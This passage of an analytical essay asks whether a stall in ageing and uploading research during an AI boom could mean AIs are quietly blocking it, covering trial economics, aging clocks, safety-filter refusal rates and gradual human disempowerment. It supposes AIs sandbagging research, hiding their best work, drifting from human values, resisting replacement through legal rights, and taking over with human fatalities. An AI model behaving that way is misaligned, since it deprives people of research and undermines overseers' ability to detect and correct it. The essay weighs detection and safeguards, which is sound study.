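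More than one explanation can be true. A lack of money, cautious regulators and hard biology already slow ageing research, without any AI blocking it.

### How fast should progress be?

Slow progress needs explaining only if people had good reason to expect faster progress. In the best-known forecast, *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei predicted that powerful AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. That period starts when there is an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

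Amodei argues that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, and many come later than they could have. Biologists knew about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. Amodei concludes that a shortage of talent holds back such discoveries and that AIs could make them at least ten times as fast. He is very sceptical that AIs could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take time and some have to wait for the results of others.

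Amodei's list of likely results includes a doubling of the human lifespan to 150, which he calls "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 during the twentieth century. One online critic found the extrapolation ridiculous, arguing that medicine has not lengthened the maximum human lifespan at all. Amodei concedes that the earlier gains came mostly from preventing early deaths, but points to drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent.

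The critic is right about the trend. If the yearly risk of death kept doubling with every eight years of age, doctors could raise life expectancy from 80 to 150 only by cutting the risk at every age by a factor of about 430. The forecast therefore depends on slowing or reversing ageing, which nobody has yet done in people.

Niko McCarty, a science writer, likes Amodei's vision but doubts that biology is ready for it. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty argues that slow experiments and poor data hold biologists back more than a lack of computing power does. Human cells divide about once a day, and copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells can take a week. Researchers cannot even reliably predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in a bacterium. When scientists deleted one important gene in mice, about 40 per cent of the animals died as newborns and the rest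 seemed normal.

Results also often fail to replicate for reasons unrelated to anyone's motives. McCarty quotes a researcher whose London laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket had spoiled an experiment. Such failures are so common in ordinary biology that an observer could not infer much from a few more.

Amodei agrees about most of these obstacles and expects AIs to find ways around them over time. The two men differ mainly over how long that would take. But Amodei's essay describes a world in which everything goes right, and it leaves out unaligned AIs. His forecast is closer to an upper limit than to a middle estimate, so a boom that fell short of it would not by itself be suspicious.

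Amodei's forecast doesn't help show whether AIs are blocking uploading. He thinks uploading is almost certainly possible in principle but probably outside his 5 to 10 years, even with powerful AI. Even an optimist would therefore not be surprised if a ten-year boom produced no upload, though he would at least be disappointed if it didn't slow ageing at all.

It is too early to say whether Amodei was right. He thought powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026, and even then the period he forecast would end between 2031 and 2036. In September 2026, IBTimes Australia's *Can AI Help Reverse Aging?* reported that nobody had yet proved that any therapy extends healthy human life.

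### Waiting for people to age

AI has so far saved time mainly before human trials begin. Insilico Medicine, which designs drugs with AI, developed rentosertib to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. According to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, the company took about 18 months to go from choosing a target in the body to naming a candidate drug, a process that typically takes three to five years. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* warns that such figures come from the industry.

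Patients in the first trial of whether the drug helped the lungs took it for 12 weeks, but the trial itself took much longer. *Preliminary phase 2a readout for a novel drug* reports that enrolment began in April 2023 and the last patient's final visit was in August 2024, 16 months later. If a drug normally needs four years of design and eight of trials, cutting the design to 18 months shortens the whole process by only about a fifth, and even instant design would leave eight years of trials.

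Amodei answers that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect a benefit. Regulators approved the first Covid vaccines within about nine months, and he thinks very effective drugs could get through in about a year. But researchers can count infections within months in a pandemic, while ageing takes decades, and Amodei accepts that drugs against it need a faster test.

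A worked example gives an idea of the difference. Suppose a drug cuts the yearly risk of death by a fifth from the first day, and researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting this. By a standard formula, they have to wait for about

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln 0.8)² = 630 deaths,

where 1.96 and 0.84 reflect how often they are willing to see an effect that isn't there or miss one that is. They recruit 6,000 people and give half of them the drug. At 70, about 2 per cent of people like these die each year, and the risk doubles every eight years.

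The alternative is an *ageing clock*, a statistical model that estimates a person's age from measurements such as the proteins in a blood sample. If the drug lowers that estimate by an average of three years, and individual changes have a standard deviation of five years, the researchers need only 44 people in each group.

| Trial | People | Length of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Count deaths, starting at age 70 | 6,000 | About 5 years |
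| Count deaths, starting at age 50 | 6,000 | About 16 years |
| Read an ageing clock | 88 | 12 weeks |

Even if each clock trial took 16 months including recruitment, researchers could finish three in a row before the shorter of the two death-counting trials ended. AIs could also run hundreds of clock trials at once. But no trial could quickly prove that a treatment lets people reach 150, since 70-year-old volunteers would need another 80 years to get there.

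Aging clocks predict illness and death, but it is hard to know whether to trust them when testing a drug. *Organ-specific proteomic aging clocks predict disease and longevity across diverse populations* (2025) built clocks for ten organs from the blood proteins of 43,616 British people and confirmed their accuracy on smaller groups in China and the United States. People whose organs looked old for their age got ill and died sooner, even after allowing for known clinical and genetic risks. But a drug might change the proteins a clock measures without changing what makes people die.

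Fight Aging!'s *What Can Be Learned About Aging Clocks from Existing Clinical Trial Data* points out that an aging clock may overstate or understate a treatment's effect, and that nobody can yet tell in advance which. To find out, researchers have to give people a treatment that changes the clock and wait to see whether they live longer. However clever the researchers are, they need at least one long trial before they can replace long trials with short ones that rely on clocks. They can save some time by running new clocks on data from finished trials.

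Quick trials also don't always show whether a drug extends life. In a British trial listed in the ISRCTN registry, which a research ethics committee approved in 2024, healthy older volunteers take metformin or one of two other drugs for three weeks. Researchers then check whether the volunteers have fewer worn-out cells in their fat. The trial has no placebo group, so a drop could have some other cause, and even a drop caused by the drug would not show that anyone would live longer.

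### What AI does in ageing research now

Rentosertib is one of the best-documented cases. Insilico used AI to find the drug's target protein and to design the molecule. In a 16-month trial at 21 Chinese sites, 71 patients received a placebo or one of three dosing schedules. Patients who took 60 mg once a day gained an average of 98.4 ml of lung capacity, while those on the placebo lost 20.3 ml.

In September 2026, the company published a second analysis of the same trial. The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers* reports that the researchers measured 2,841 proteins in blood from 42 of the patients and ran the results through six ageing clocks. On all six, the treated patients looked younger than those on the placebo. The effect was largest after four weeks in patients who took 30 mg twice a day. They looked 2.7 to 3.5 years younger than expected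 on the clocks that estimate calendar age.

The referees were not convinced that the drug had slowed ageing. Their comments and the company's replies appear in the paper's *Peer Review File* (2026). Each group had only about ten patients, and all 42 had finished the trial without severe side effects, which could have skewed the sample. Several clocks had drifted back towards their starting point by the twelfth week. Lung disease also changes the proteins in the blood, so a drug that healed the lungs might make a patient look younger without affecting ageing anywhere else.

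The dosing schedule that helped the lungs most did not change the ageing clocks most. The company took this as a sign that the clocks were detecting more than healthier lungs. One referee saw the lack of a clear link between dose and effect as a weakness. With ten people in a group, either could be right. According to The Next Web, the authors say they cannot yet tell whether the drug slowed ageing or only treated the lungs. A larger trial of about 320 patients began in July 2026, but it will test only whether the drug works for the lung disease.

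In its reply to the referees, Insilico pointed out that its sample was normal for the field. In a review of 22 human trials of rapamycin, the median trial had 38 participants and lasted 82 days. This weakens the field's case more than the company's, since trials that small could miss a useful drug. The small trials may also mean that nobody is paying for bigger ones.

In another project, OpenAI and Retro Biosciences, a company that hopes to add ten healthy years to human life, used an AI model to redesign the proteins that can turn an adult cell back into a stem cell. The natural versions convert fewer than one cell in 1,000. In 2025, the companies reported that their versions raised the markers of this change more than 50-fold and that the treated cells had less DNA damage. IBTimes Australia notes that this was laboratory work and that researchers still have to find out whether the new proteins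 are safe and effective enough for further testing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has invested $180 million in Retro, so the people reporting these results have a stake in them.

Neither case looks like blocking. People asked AI systems to help with ageing research, and the systems produced designs that people could test.

### Refusals that people have ordered

AI systems already refuse some biology work because people have told them to, which makes these refusals a form of regulation by people. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have put extra safeguards on their most capable models to stop them from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The companies publish the policy and the reason for it.

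The safeguards can also stop honest researchers. Many experimental treatments for ageing use modified viruses to carry genes into cells, and a filter could wrongly flag a question about such a virus as dangerous. Anthropic's researchers reported in January 2025 that their filters increased the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. A year later, they described a version that refused about 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic.

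Both figures cover all users, most of whom never ask about biology. If biology made up 1 per cent of requests and accounted for all of these refusals, the filters would have stopped 38 per cent of biology requests at the earlier rate and 5 per cent at the later one. The true figures are probably much lower, but refusals could still be a serious nuisance in a small field without showing up in an average over all users. If developers published refusal rates for each branch of science, ageing researchers could see how much the safeguards hinder their work. Later observers would also have a baseline for comparison if AIs began refusing work that no human rule forbade.

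### Would anyone notice?

Barnett expects AI's influence on society to be largely transparent, and much of it would be. Budgets and laws are mostly public, so people could find neglect or overregulation by reading them. A conspiracy among many AI firms would probably leak within a few years. Deaths are easy to count, and advisers couldn't hide from people that their parents were still dying at 85.

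The cause of the stall would be much harder to identify. In jacob_cannell's story, people would get the funding figures, the reasons for turning down a trial and the comparisons between laboratories through the AI assistants they had begun to suspect. An AI could also do worse research than it was capable of, and people who had never seen its best work might not notice.

According to the essay that started the 2023 thread, people who smell smoke often do nothing, because it may only be someone's bad cooking and they don't want to look foolish. The essay argues that when many people have to act together, being 99 per cent sure is very different from being 90 per cent sure. The observer with the suspicious replications was just over 50 per cent sure. To reach 99 per cent, he would need further evidence about 94 times as likely with blocking as without it.

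One participant in the thread proposed using several AIs built in unrelated ways. He took the idea from aircraft software, where separate teams write the same program and the controls follow the majority. People could ask such AIs to check one another's research, and an AI that wanted to block it would have to persuade the others. But another participant expected the most powerful AIs to be copies or close variants of a single model, in which case asking ten of them would be little better than asking one.

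Barnett therefore has good grounds for saying that people would notice the stall, but weaker grounds for saying that they would see its cause. Even without being certain of the cause, a government could fund a laboratory that worked without AI advisers and repeated a sample of the experiments that AIs had reported as failures. If the problem was neglect, the laboratory would do some of the missing research, and if AIs were blocking research, it might catch them. It would need scientists who could still run experiments and judge the results themselves, and few might be left after a few decades of relying on AIs.

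## What people could afford if AIs own most of the economy

Somebody would have to pay for that laboratory, and after a few decades of such a boom people might own only a small fraction of the economy, though that could still be a great deal of money. In a comment of April 2024, Barnett contrasted two futures in which humans receive less than 1 per cent of the world's income, one where they live in comfort and one where they live in misery. The human share is the same in both, so we can infer little from it alone about how people live.

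The International Monetary Fund estimates that world output was about $117 trillion in 2025, or roughly $14,200 for each of 8.2 billion people. If AIs made the economy 100 times larger while the number of people stayed the same, a human share of 1 per cent would equal everything the world produces now. A share of 0.01 per cent would be about $1.2 trillion a year, or about 39 cents a day for each person. Average income would fall if the human share shrank by a larger factor than the economy grew.

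### Land and energy at ten times the price

These sums assume today's prices. AI labour would make many things cheaper, but it can't make more land, and AIs would need a lot of energy. Suppose land and energy became ten times as expensive while other prices stayed the same. Someone who spends a fifth of their income on land and energy, including what is used to produce their food, would need 2.8 times as much money to buy the same things (0.8 + 0.2 × 10). A poorer person who spends half their income on them would need 5.5 times as much.

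| Human share of an economy 100 times larger | Income per person | What it would buy, in today's terms, after the price rise |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $142,000 | $51,000 |
| 1% | $14,200 | $5,100 |
| 0.1% | $1,420 | $260 |
| 0.01% | $142 | $26 |

The last column assumes that people in the top two rows spend a fifth of their income on land and energy, and that people in the bottom two rows spend half. It overstates the loss somewhat, because people would use less of whatever became expensive. Cheap AI labour would offset only part of the loss. If everything except land and energy fell to a tenth of its current price, the person on $14,200 could buy what $6,800 buys today instead of what $5,100 buys, and the person on $1,420 would gain very little.

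*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could go short of necessities in a booming economy, as AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials and suppliers gradually drop human customers for more profitable ones. Wheat shows how this might work. A hectare of good wheat land yields about eight tonnes a year, worth roughly $1,600 at recent prices. Covered with solar panels, the same hectare could produce about 600 megawatt-hours of electricity a year, worth $24,000 at $40 per megawatt-hour. Panels cost far more than seed, and there is plenty of desert to cover first, so solar power doesn't threaten wheat production yet. But if the economy kept doubling its energy use, energy producers would eventually bid for wheat fields too.

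### Wages after automation

Most people live on wages. Kulveit and colleagues note that pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Because people do most of the work and most of the buying, the economy produces things people want, such as coffee. If AIs do the work instead, people will lose their wages and stop much of their spending unless they have another income.

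Economists disagree about how far wages would fall. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect the share of income that goes to the owners of capital (machines, buildings, software and everything else productive besides labour) to rise to 100 per cent once machines can do every job. They borrow their framework from Thomas Piketty, who argued that the rich pull further ahead because they save more and earn better returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because when there are more tools than workers to use them, tools lose value and labour gains it, which counteracts the widening gap. This would no longer happen if robots could work without people.

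Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that a rising share of income for capital is plausible, but a share of 100 per cent is a "knife-edge" case. It requires either that machines replace people perfectly in every task or that capital keeps accumulating forever. Savers want a return of perhaps 3 to 5 per cent a year on top of the cost of replacing what wears out. If land or anything else runs short, extra machines earn less, until saving is no longer worthwhile. Fast progress also makes last year's AI hardware obsolete, which raises the cost of owning it. Capital's share might therefore stop rising at 60 or 70 per cent.

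The dispute turns on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily firms swap workers for machines. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20 per cent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. In the textbook model, when capital per worker grows by a factor *k*, the ratio of capital's income to labour's income changes by a factor of

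*k*^((σ − 1)/σ),

where σ is the elasticity. Start with 40 per cent of income going to capital and 60 per cent to labour, and let capital per worker grow a hundredfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, close to what most studies of the past find, capital's share collapses to under 1 per cent and wages rise 2.7 times. With an elasticity of 2, capital's share climbs to 87 per cent and wages rise 4.6 times. Workers end up with a far smaller slice in the second case and are better off, because the total has grown so much more.

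That comfort disappears if machines become perfect substitutes. An employer will then pay a person no more than it costs to have a machine do the same job, so if the machine costs $500 a year to run, the person can earn at most $500 a year. Albrecht thinks there is a big gap between easy substitution and perfect substitution, and he is right about today's economy and probably about the early part of a boom. But an AI that can do any job as well as a person is by definition a perfect substitute, except where the customer specifically wants a human. People may well keep wanting human teachers and hairdressers, but such jobs would mostly pass money from one human to another, and AIs with no fondness for people would have no reason to add to it. In a simple simulation by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for a time and then collapse before machines take over the last tasks, so good wages during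 the boom would not prove that wages were safe.

### Who owns the rest

Without wages, people would live on what they own or on what a government gives them. Trammell and Patel write that about 25 per cent of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own, and that 42 per cent held no stocks in 2022. Real estate, usually the family home, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of the country. They consider a cheap house one of the worst assets to hold during such a change, because it isn't used to build robots or run computers. Land might do better, and the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of Montana pasture. But most of a house's price comes from the building and from being near other people, and they expect both to matter less.

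The best investments may also be closed to most people. Privately held companies, including many AI companies, hold 19 per cent of American corporate capital, up from 8 per cent in 2000. The sultan of Oman can buy shares directly in xAI, for example, while ordinary savers cannot. Poor countries would also lose a way of catching up with rich ones. For 75 years they have on average grown faster by giving underused workers better equipment, which would no longer help if nobody needed workers. Trammell and Patel conclude that countries' incomes per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with.

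Average income could be far higher than what most people receive. If people received 1 per cent of the enlarged economy, but the richest tenth of them got nine-tenths of that, everyone else would average about $1,600 a year.

Trammell and Patel write about inequality among people, but their reasoning also applies between people and AIs. Suppose AIs and humans each own half of everything and earn 20 per cent a year. AIs reinvest all of their return, while humans spend half of theirs and reinvest the rest. After 53 years the human share has fallen to 1 per cent without any theft, and people are 156 times richer. The whole economy would have to grow about 8,000-fold, which may be impossible on one planet. If the human share shrinks because AIs save more, people would lose influence but have little trouble paying their bills, at least while land and energy stay affordable. A person who expected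 to live for centuries might also save more than one who expected to die at 85, so life extension could slow the decline.

### Research follows paying customers

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (March 2026) predicts "chronic capital starvation" for industries that serve people, as investment goes to AI infrastructure. That would follow if people could not pay. If they could, investors would have no reason to turn them away just for being a small part of the market. The table above includes both cases. With a 1 per cent share, people would have as much to spend on medical research as the whole world has now. With 0.01 per cent shared equally, they would spend everything on food.

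There is good evidence from medicine that research responds to money. *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), by Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn, used the American baby boom as a natural experiment. Young and middle-aged people take different drugs, so as the large postwar generation aged, some drug markets grew and others shrank for reasons unrelated to scientific progress. Acemoglu and Linn estimated the potential market for each class of drug from population, income and survey data on how much people of each age spent on it. They then compared these estimates with the drugs that American regulators approved between 1970 and 2000. When the potential market for a class of drugs grew by 1 per cent, the number of new drugs in that class rose by about 4 to 6 per cent.

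Pierre Dubois and three colleagues found a much weaker response in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2015), which used sales from many countries. They estimated that a 1 per cent larger market leads to about 0.23 per cent more new drugs, and that each additional drug requires roughly $2.5 billion in extra revenue. The two results differ by a factor of about twenty. If human spending on medicine fell to a hundredth of its present level, the lower estimate implies about 65 per cent fewer new drugs each year, while the higher one, of 4 per cent or more, implies practically none. Both calculations go far beyond the data, so it seems safe to say only that much less money would mean less research.

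When patients have almost nothing to spend, few new drugs are developed for their diseases. Patrice Trouiller and colleagues found that 16 of the 1,393 new drugs that came to market between 1975 and 1999 were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis, although these made up around 12 per cent of the world's disease burden. Belen Pedrique and colleagues searched drug regulators' records for 2000 to 2011 and found 850 new products. Of these, 37 were for neglected diseases, and most of the 37 were new uses or new versions of existing medicines. Four of the 336 entirely new chemical substances were for neglected diseases, as were only about 1 per cent of nearly 150,000 registered clinical trials.

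Drug companies neglected sleeping sickness because they spent their money where they expected to earn it back. They weren't hostile to the patients and didn't suppress a cure, and in Barnett's terms their motives were thoroughly banal. The gap has narrowed a little since, mainly because governments and charities paid to narrow it.

Ageing might escape the neglect that sleeping sickness has suffered, because everyone ages, whereas sleeping sickness almost never strikes the rich. Suppose humans keep only 0.01 per cent of the enlarged economy, but a thousand people own nearly all of that. Each of them would have more than $1 billion a year, and most would presumably spend some of it trying to live longer. Humanity might therefore get a treatment for ageing that it could not afford to develop if the same income were shared equally. Whether anyone else received it would depend on the price of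 each dose. A pill can become very cheap once its patent runs out, but each upload would need its own scan, and the running costs would be largely for hardware and energy, which AIs would also be bidding for.

### Cures made for other reasons

People might get more medicine than they could pay for, because a discovery made for one customer often serves another. Eflornithine began as a possible cancer drug, and doctors later found that it cured a deadly form of sleeping sickness. Its manufacturer stopped making it in the 1990s because the patients had no money. Production resumed around 2001, after another company started selling the same substance in a cream that slows women's facial hair growth. Ivermectin, which protects millions of people against river blindness, was first a drug for worms in livestock.

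AIs do not age or get parasitic worms, so they would share fewer needs with people than livestock do. But they might still want much of the same equipment. Chip makers use electron microscopes to inspect their products, and faster microscopes would also help to map brains. Better software for predicting how proteins fold would be useful to an AI that made materials or fuels with microbes. Such advances would probably help uploading more than life extension, because uploading depends more on microscopes and computers, while treating ageing depends on facts about human bodies that only people have a reason to learn.

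AI labour would also make the research cheaper. Suppose a treatment costs $2 billion to develop today, half for the thinking and laboratory work and half for the trials. If AIs cut the first half to a hundredth, the total falls to $1.01 billion. Nearly all of that is for the trials, which need buildings, human or robot nurses, and food for the volunteers. If AIs also did the nursing and paperwork, the trials might become ten times cheaper, which would bring the total down to $110 million. That is about one cent for each person now alive, which even people living on $142 a year could afford if someone collected the money.

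Neglect could explain a complete stall in life extension and mind uploading only if people were very poor or very badly organised. A human share of about 1 per cent of a much larger economy would not make people poor enough.

### Gradual disempowerment

Governments could tax AIs and pay for ageing research, as long as they still cared what people wanted. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would. Their argument, published in January 2025, is the fullest account of how people could lose control without AIs attacking them or plotting together. In assuming no attack or plot, they start from much the same picture as Barnett.

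Kulveit and colleagues begin with two reasons that large institutions serve people. The first is that people steer them openly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The second is that institutions need people to do the work, pay the taxes and carry on the customs, so an institution that ruined those people would fail. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is more important, and easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without this kind of control. If AIs can do what people do, institutions will no longer need people.

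A firm that insists on human approval for every decision loses to one that lets AIs decide. AIs can work around the clock and are cheap to copy. Wage laws and payroll taxes apply to human workers but not to AIs. People who expect machines to take a job stop training for it, and the resulting shortage of trained workers gives firms another reason to buy machines. At first, people may grow richer while their share of the economy falls, which the paper calls *relative disempowerment*. It calls the later stage, in which they struggle to meet basic needs, *absolute disempowerment*.

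On culture, Kulveit and colleagues argue that ideas have always needed people to carry them, so an idea that destroyed its believers tended to disappear with them. That limit would be gone once AIs could pass ideas to other AIs. They give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's chatbot sometimes took on a moody character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations, the posts became training material, and later models from other companies could slip into the same character after a few lines of prompting. An idea that suits machines could in principle spread this way even if it does people no good. This could affect medicine, because whether people demand longer lives depends partly on culture, and a public that got most of its opinions from AIs might stop demanding them. Kulveit and colleagues also imagine that progress in biology makes pleasant drugs abundant while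 necessities run short.

Finally, states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Historians have traced schooling and voting rights partly to governments' need for skilled workers and willing soldiers. A government funded by taxes on AI firms needs those workers and soldiers less. If machines also do the policing, the government doesn't have to worry that police will refuse to fire on a crowd. Elections might continue, but politicians would turn to AIs for advice on which laws to pass and what existing laws mean.

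Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy institution to rescue a failing one, for example by having the state support people who have lost their wages, only moves the problem. If citizens depend on government payments and the government no longer depends on their taxes, it has less need to listen to them. Companies enriched by AI would also use their money to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues offer several partial remedies but say that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan.

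### How well the argument holds up

The best evidence for the part about states comes from countries that depend on oil. In Saudi Arabia and Oman, people can expect to live to nearly 80, and the state pays for most medical care. Citizens have little political power but fairly comfortable lives, so they are relatively but not absolutely disempowered. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the tokens (units of text) that AI models process, wrongly includes Saudi Arabia and Oman, alongside Venezuela, among resource-rich states where most citizens live in abject poverty. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one.

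These cases suggest that a government can provide good medicine to people it does not need. They are only partly reassuring, because Saudi rulers are humans who get old, want hospitals for their own families, and could face a revolt. A government run by AIs with an automated police force would have none of these reasons to provide good medicine. The Norwegian example supports the paper's advice to pass the tax before governments stop depending on their citizens.

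The tax would not have to be heavy, since one per cent of an economy 100 times larger than today's would give everyone the present average income. Trammell and Patel favour a steep worldwide tax on capital. Albrecht objects that such a tax would hurt people while they still work for wages, because investors would buy fewer of the machines that make workers productive. If both arguments are right, the tax would do more good and less harm later on, but it is easiest to pass early, and people may eventually lack the votes for it.

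*How to Count AIs* (2026) is more confident about politics. It proposes a legal form for AI agents, the A-corp, and considers the objection that A-corps would pile up wealth and speed human disempowerment. It replies that the gains from automation have to go somewhere, that governments can redistribute them, and that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. This works as long as the voters are human. In one story in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), robots enter the workforce in 2030 as legal persons, promising to give their earnings to charity. They soon become the main producers and consumers, and then most of the electorate. Share prices no longer reflect much about how people live, and humans cannot win a vote even when they all agree. Promising that only humans will ever vote would prevent this if people kept the promise.

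Jedlička (2026), a philosopher in Prague, makes a different criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He argues that stories of gradual decline contain plenty of feedback that makes things worse but none that makes them better, so society slides towards ruin without anyone resisting. In reality, he says, people react to what they think is coming, as savers do when they hear a rumour of failure and empty a sound bank. Fear of AI could cause strikes, bans or a split between countries long before AI had changed much. He calls such a break a *social singularity*, by analogy with the technological singularity.

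Jedlička is right that people would resist, but Kulveit and colleagues do discuss this and give reasons to think resistance would fail. They expect companies and countries that hold back to lose out to those that don't. His point makes a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't improve the odds of a good outcome. A country that banned advanced AI might keep its citizens in charge but leave them without the cheap research that could have lengthened their lives.

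People can hand over decisions without losing control, as they do every day with doctors and pilots, whom they can dismiss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic way of getting it back. By that test, a country that took all its medical advice from AIs would still be in control if it could switch advisers and had people who could tell whether the new ones were better.

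### Rival AIs that take no cut

The main objection in the 2023 thread was that people would never let AIs own most of the economy. If everyone can see AIs gaining money and influence, the critic asked, why wouldn't people train competing AIs that keep nothing for themselves? Unlike an immigrant worker, an AI can be redesigned, so employers could ask for one with different habits, and supplying it would be enormously profitable.

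Barnett expected people to try this. He thought they would eventually lose patience, because nobody can build a perfectly aligned AI and an imperfect one that takes a small cut would still be a very good deal. Each new generation of AIs would drift a little from human wishes. Once AIs were legal persons, replacing them would violate their rights. A rival could undercut their wages, but the AIs would keep what they already owned.

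The critic replied that competition between copies would push AI wages down to the cost of the computers the AIs run on, much as Hanson expects for uploads. That would leave AIs little to save, which is a strong point against the idea that they would grow rich by working. Barnett largely agreed but thought that the new, cheaper AIs would drift away from human values too. The critic admitted that AIs that had already built up capital could live on that instead.

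They then disagreed about whether the loss would continue. Barnett wrote that even a very gradual loss of control, "continuously compounded", ends with humans no longer in charge, and that the difficulty of alignment mostly affects how long this takes. The critic expected something more like a one-time loss, because mostly aligned AIs could help to align the next ones better, shrinking the errors. On this view, AIs might end up with a fixed share, perhaps 2 to 10 per cent of the company that made them, in return for good behaviour, and people would keep the rest.

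How much people keep depends heavily on whether their losses shrink over time. If they lose 5 per cent of their remaining share every year, they are down to 1 per cent of it after 90 years. If they lose 5 per cent in the first year and the loss halves each year after that, they keep about 90 per cent forever. The first year looks the same in both cases. To tell which path they were on, people would have to measure whether each generation of AIs kept less for itself than the one before, while the AIs still allowed it.

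Neither Barnett nor the critic has much evidence for his confidence. Barnett's premise that perfect alignment is out of reach seems reasonable, since engineers rarely achieve perfection in anything. But his conclusion also requires errors that keep adding up in the same direction, and many engineering errors do not. A pilot never flies a perfectly straight line, but he arrives because he keeps correcting his course. The critic's view requires people to keep the power to correct AIs and to go on using it, even when the AIs are serving them well and correcting them costs money.

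The critic also thought it would be more popular to slow AI down at some point, possibly after it had cured all diseases and made everyone very rich. People could then take their time improving themselves and choosing what came next. They would get the medical benefits while they still owned nearly everything, so what a 1 per cent share could buy would not matter for a long while. Barnett also expected people to slow AI down more than he would like, but not for centuries.

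### Fewer people and fewer possessions

jacob_cannell's forecast includes a faster fall in birth rates, which could shrink the human share further. Women now have about 2.2 children each on average worldwide, and in South Korea about 0.75. If the world average settled at one child, each generation would be about half the size of the one before, and after three generations the number of births would be down to an eighth. AI companions might push the figure lower still, if people preferred them to partners.

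If people lived on inherited property, each person would own more as the population shrank, because an only child inherits everything from two parents. A smaller population would lose mainly in politics and medicine. If AIs could vote, having fewer children would reduce the human share of the vote. Medical research would also cost more per person, because a treatment costs the same to discover however many people need it. A $10 billion project costs 8 billion people $1.25 each, but 80 million people $125 each. For someone with an income of $14,200 a year, $125 is trivial, but for someone with $142 it is nearly a year's income. A treatment for ageing would also slow the population decline if it came early enough, because people would stop dying at 85.

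People could also reduce the human share of wealth directly, by leaving property to AIs. A childless man whose closest companion for forty years was an AI might leave it his house, and courts that recognised AIs as owners would have no grounds to object. If each generation left half its wealth to AIs, the human share would halve each time, before counting any effect of growth.

People could also lose their property against their will. AIs might not seize it, for fear of endangering their own, but a government can take a great deal through taxes. For example, a retired couple living on $14,200 each might own a plot of land worth $200,000 and pay a tax of 1 per cent a year on it, or $2,000. If AIs bid up the price of land tenfold, the tax would rise to $20,000, and the couple would have to give up most of their income or sell. They would get $2 million for the plot, but the land anywhere else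 they could live would cost more too.

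## AIs that care slightly about people

People who had lost both their income and their land could survive only if someone supported them without getting anything in return. Unaligned AIs might do so. Christiano replied to Soares that even very slight concern for people could be enough, because an AI would gain so little by killing them.

### The price of keeping people alive

A civilisation that started from Earth could eventually reach about 4 billion galaxies, according to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) by Vladimir Nesov, who writes on LessWrong. Because the universe is expanding, delay puts some of them out of reach for good, and Nesov puts the loss at one galaxy every few years. If it is one every three years, an AI that waits a month loses about seven trillionths of everything it could ever own.

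Ryan Greenblatt thinks the main drawback for an AI of keeping people physically alive would be delay. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he estimates that it would slow the AI's industrial expansion by probably less than a month, and very likely less than a year. The AI could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then resume, even if it later boiled the oceans. Leaving the Earth intact would delay it longer, though probably still less than a year, because more of the growth would have to happen in space. Once the AI had spread through space, giving people a whole star would take almost none of its resources.

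These are shares of what an AI would own in the very distant future, but an AI might instead give people a share of each year's output. A billionth of today's world output is $117,000 a year, too little to run a small laboratory. An AI economy would have to be about 940 times the size of today's for a billionth of one year's output to pay for a treatment that cost $110 million to develop. But an AI willing to give up a billionth of everything it would ever own could delay its expansion by twelve years. Two AIs with the same slight concern could therefore treat people now alive very differently.

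### Reasons to expect some concern

Today's AI models learn from human writing, and their developers then train them to behave well. Nesov thinks this might leave AIs with about as much regard for people as people would have for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most of us wouldn't want the octopuses to die out if saving them were safe and took almost no resources.

Christiano similarly argues that humans spend well over a millionth of their resources on what weaker creatures want, and that training puts almost no pressure on an AI to lose such a small amount of kindness. Yudkowsky thinks that human kindness came from particular circumstances that AIs do not share, such as the need to trade favours with neighbours. Christiano answers that AIs have their own circumstances that favour kindness, because they learn to imitate people and being kind to people benefits them. He concedes that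 long training on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap would eventually remove it. His answer is persuasive for AIs made much as they are now, but applies less to AIs that other AIs design.

An AI that didn't care about people might still keep them alive for somebody who did. It might one day meet aliens who would trade for living humans. Greenblatt also takes *acausal trade* seriously. In this kind of trade, two parties that can never communicate each work out what the other wants and provide it, expecting the other to do the same. An AI might spare people because it expected a distant civilisation to do it a favour in return. It might also suspect that it was in a simulation run by someone who would reward it for sparing them.

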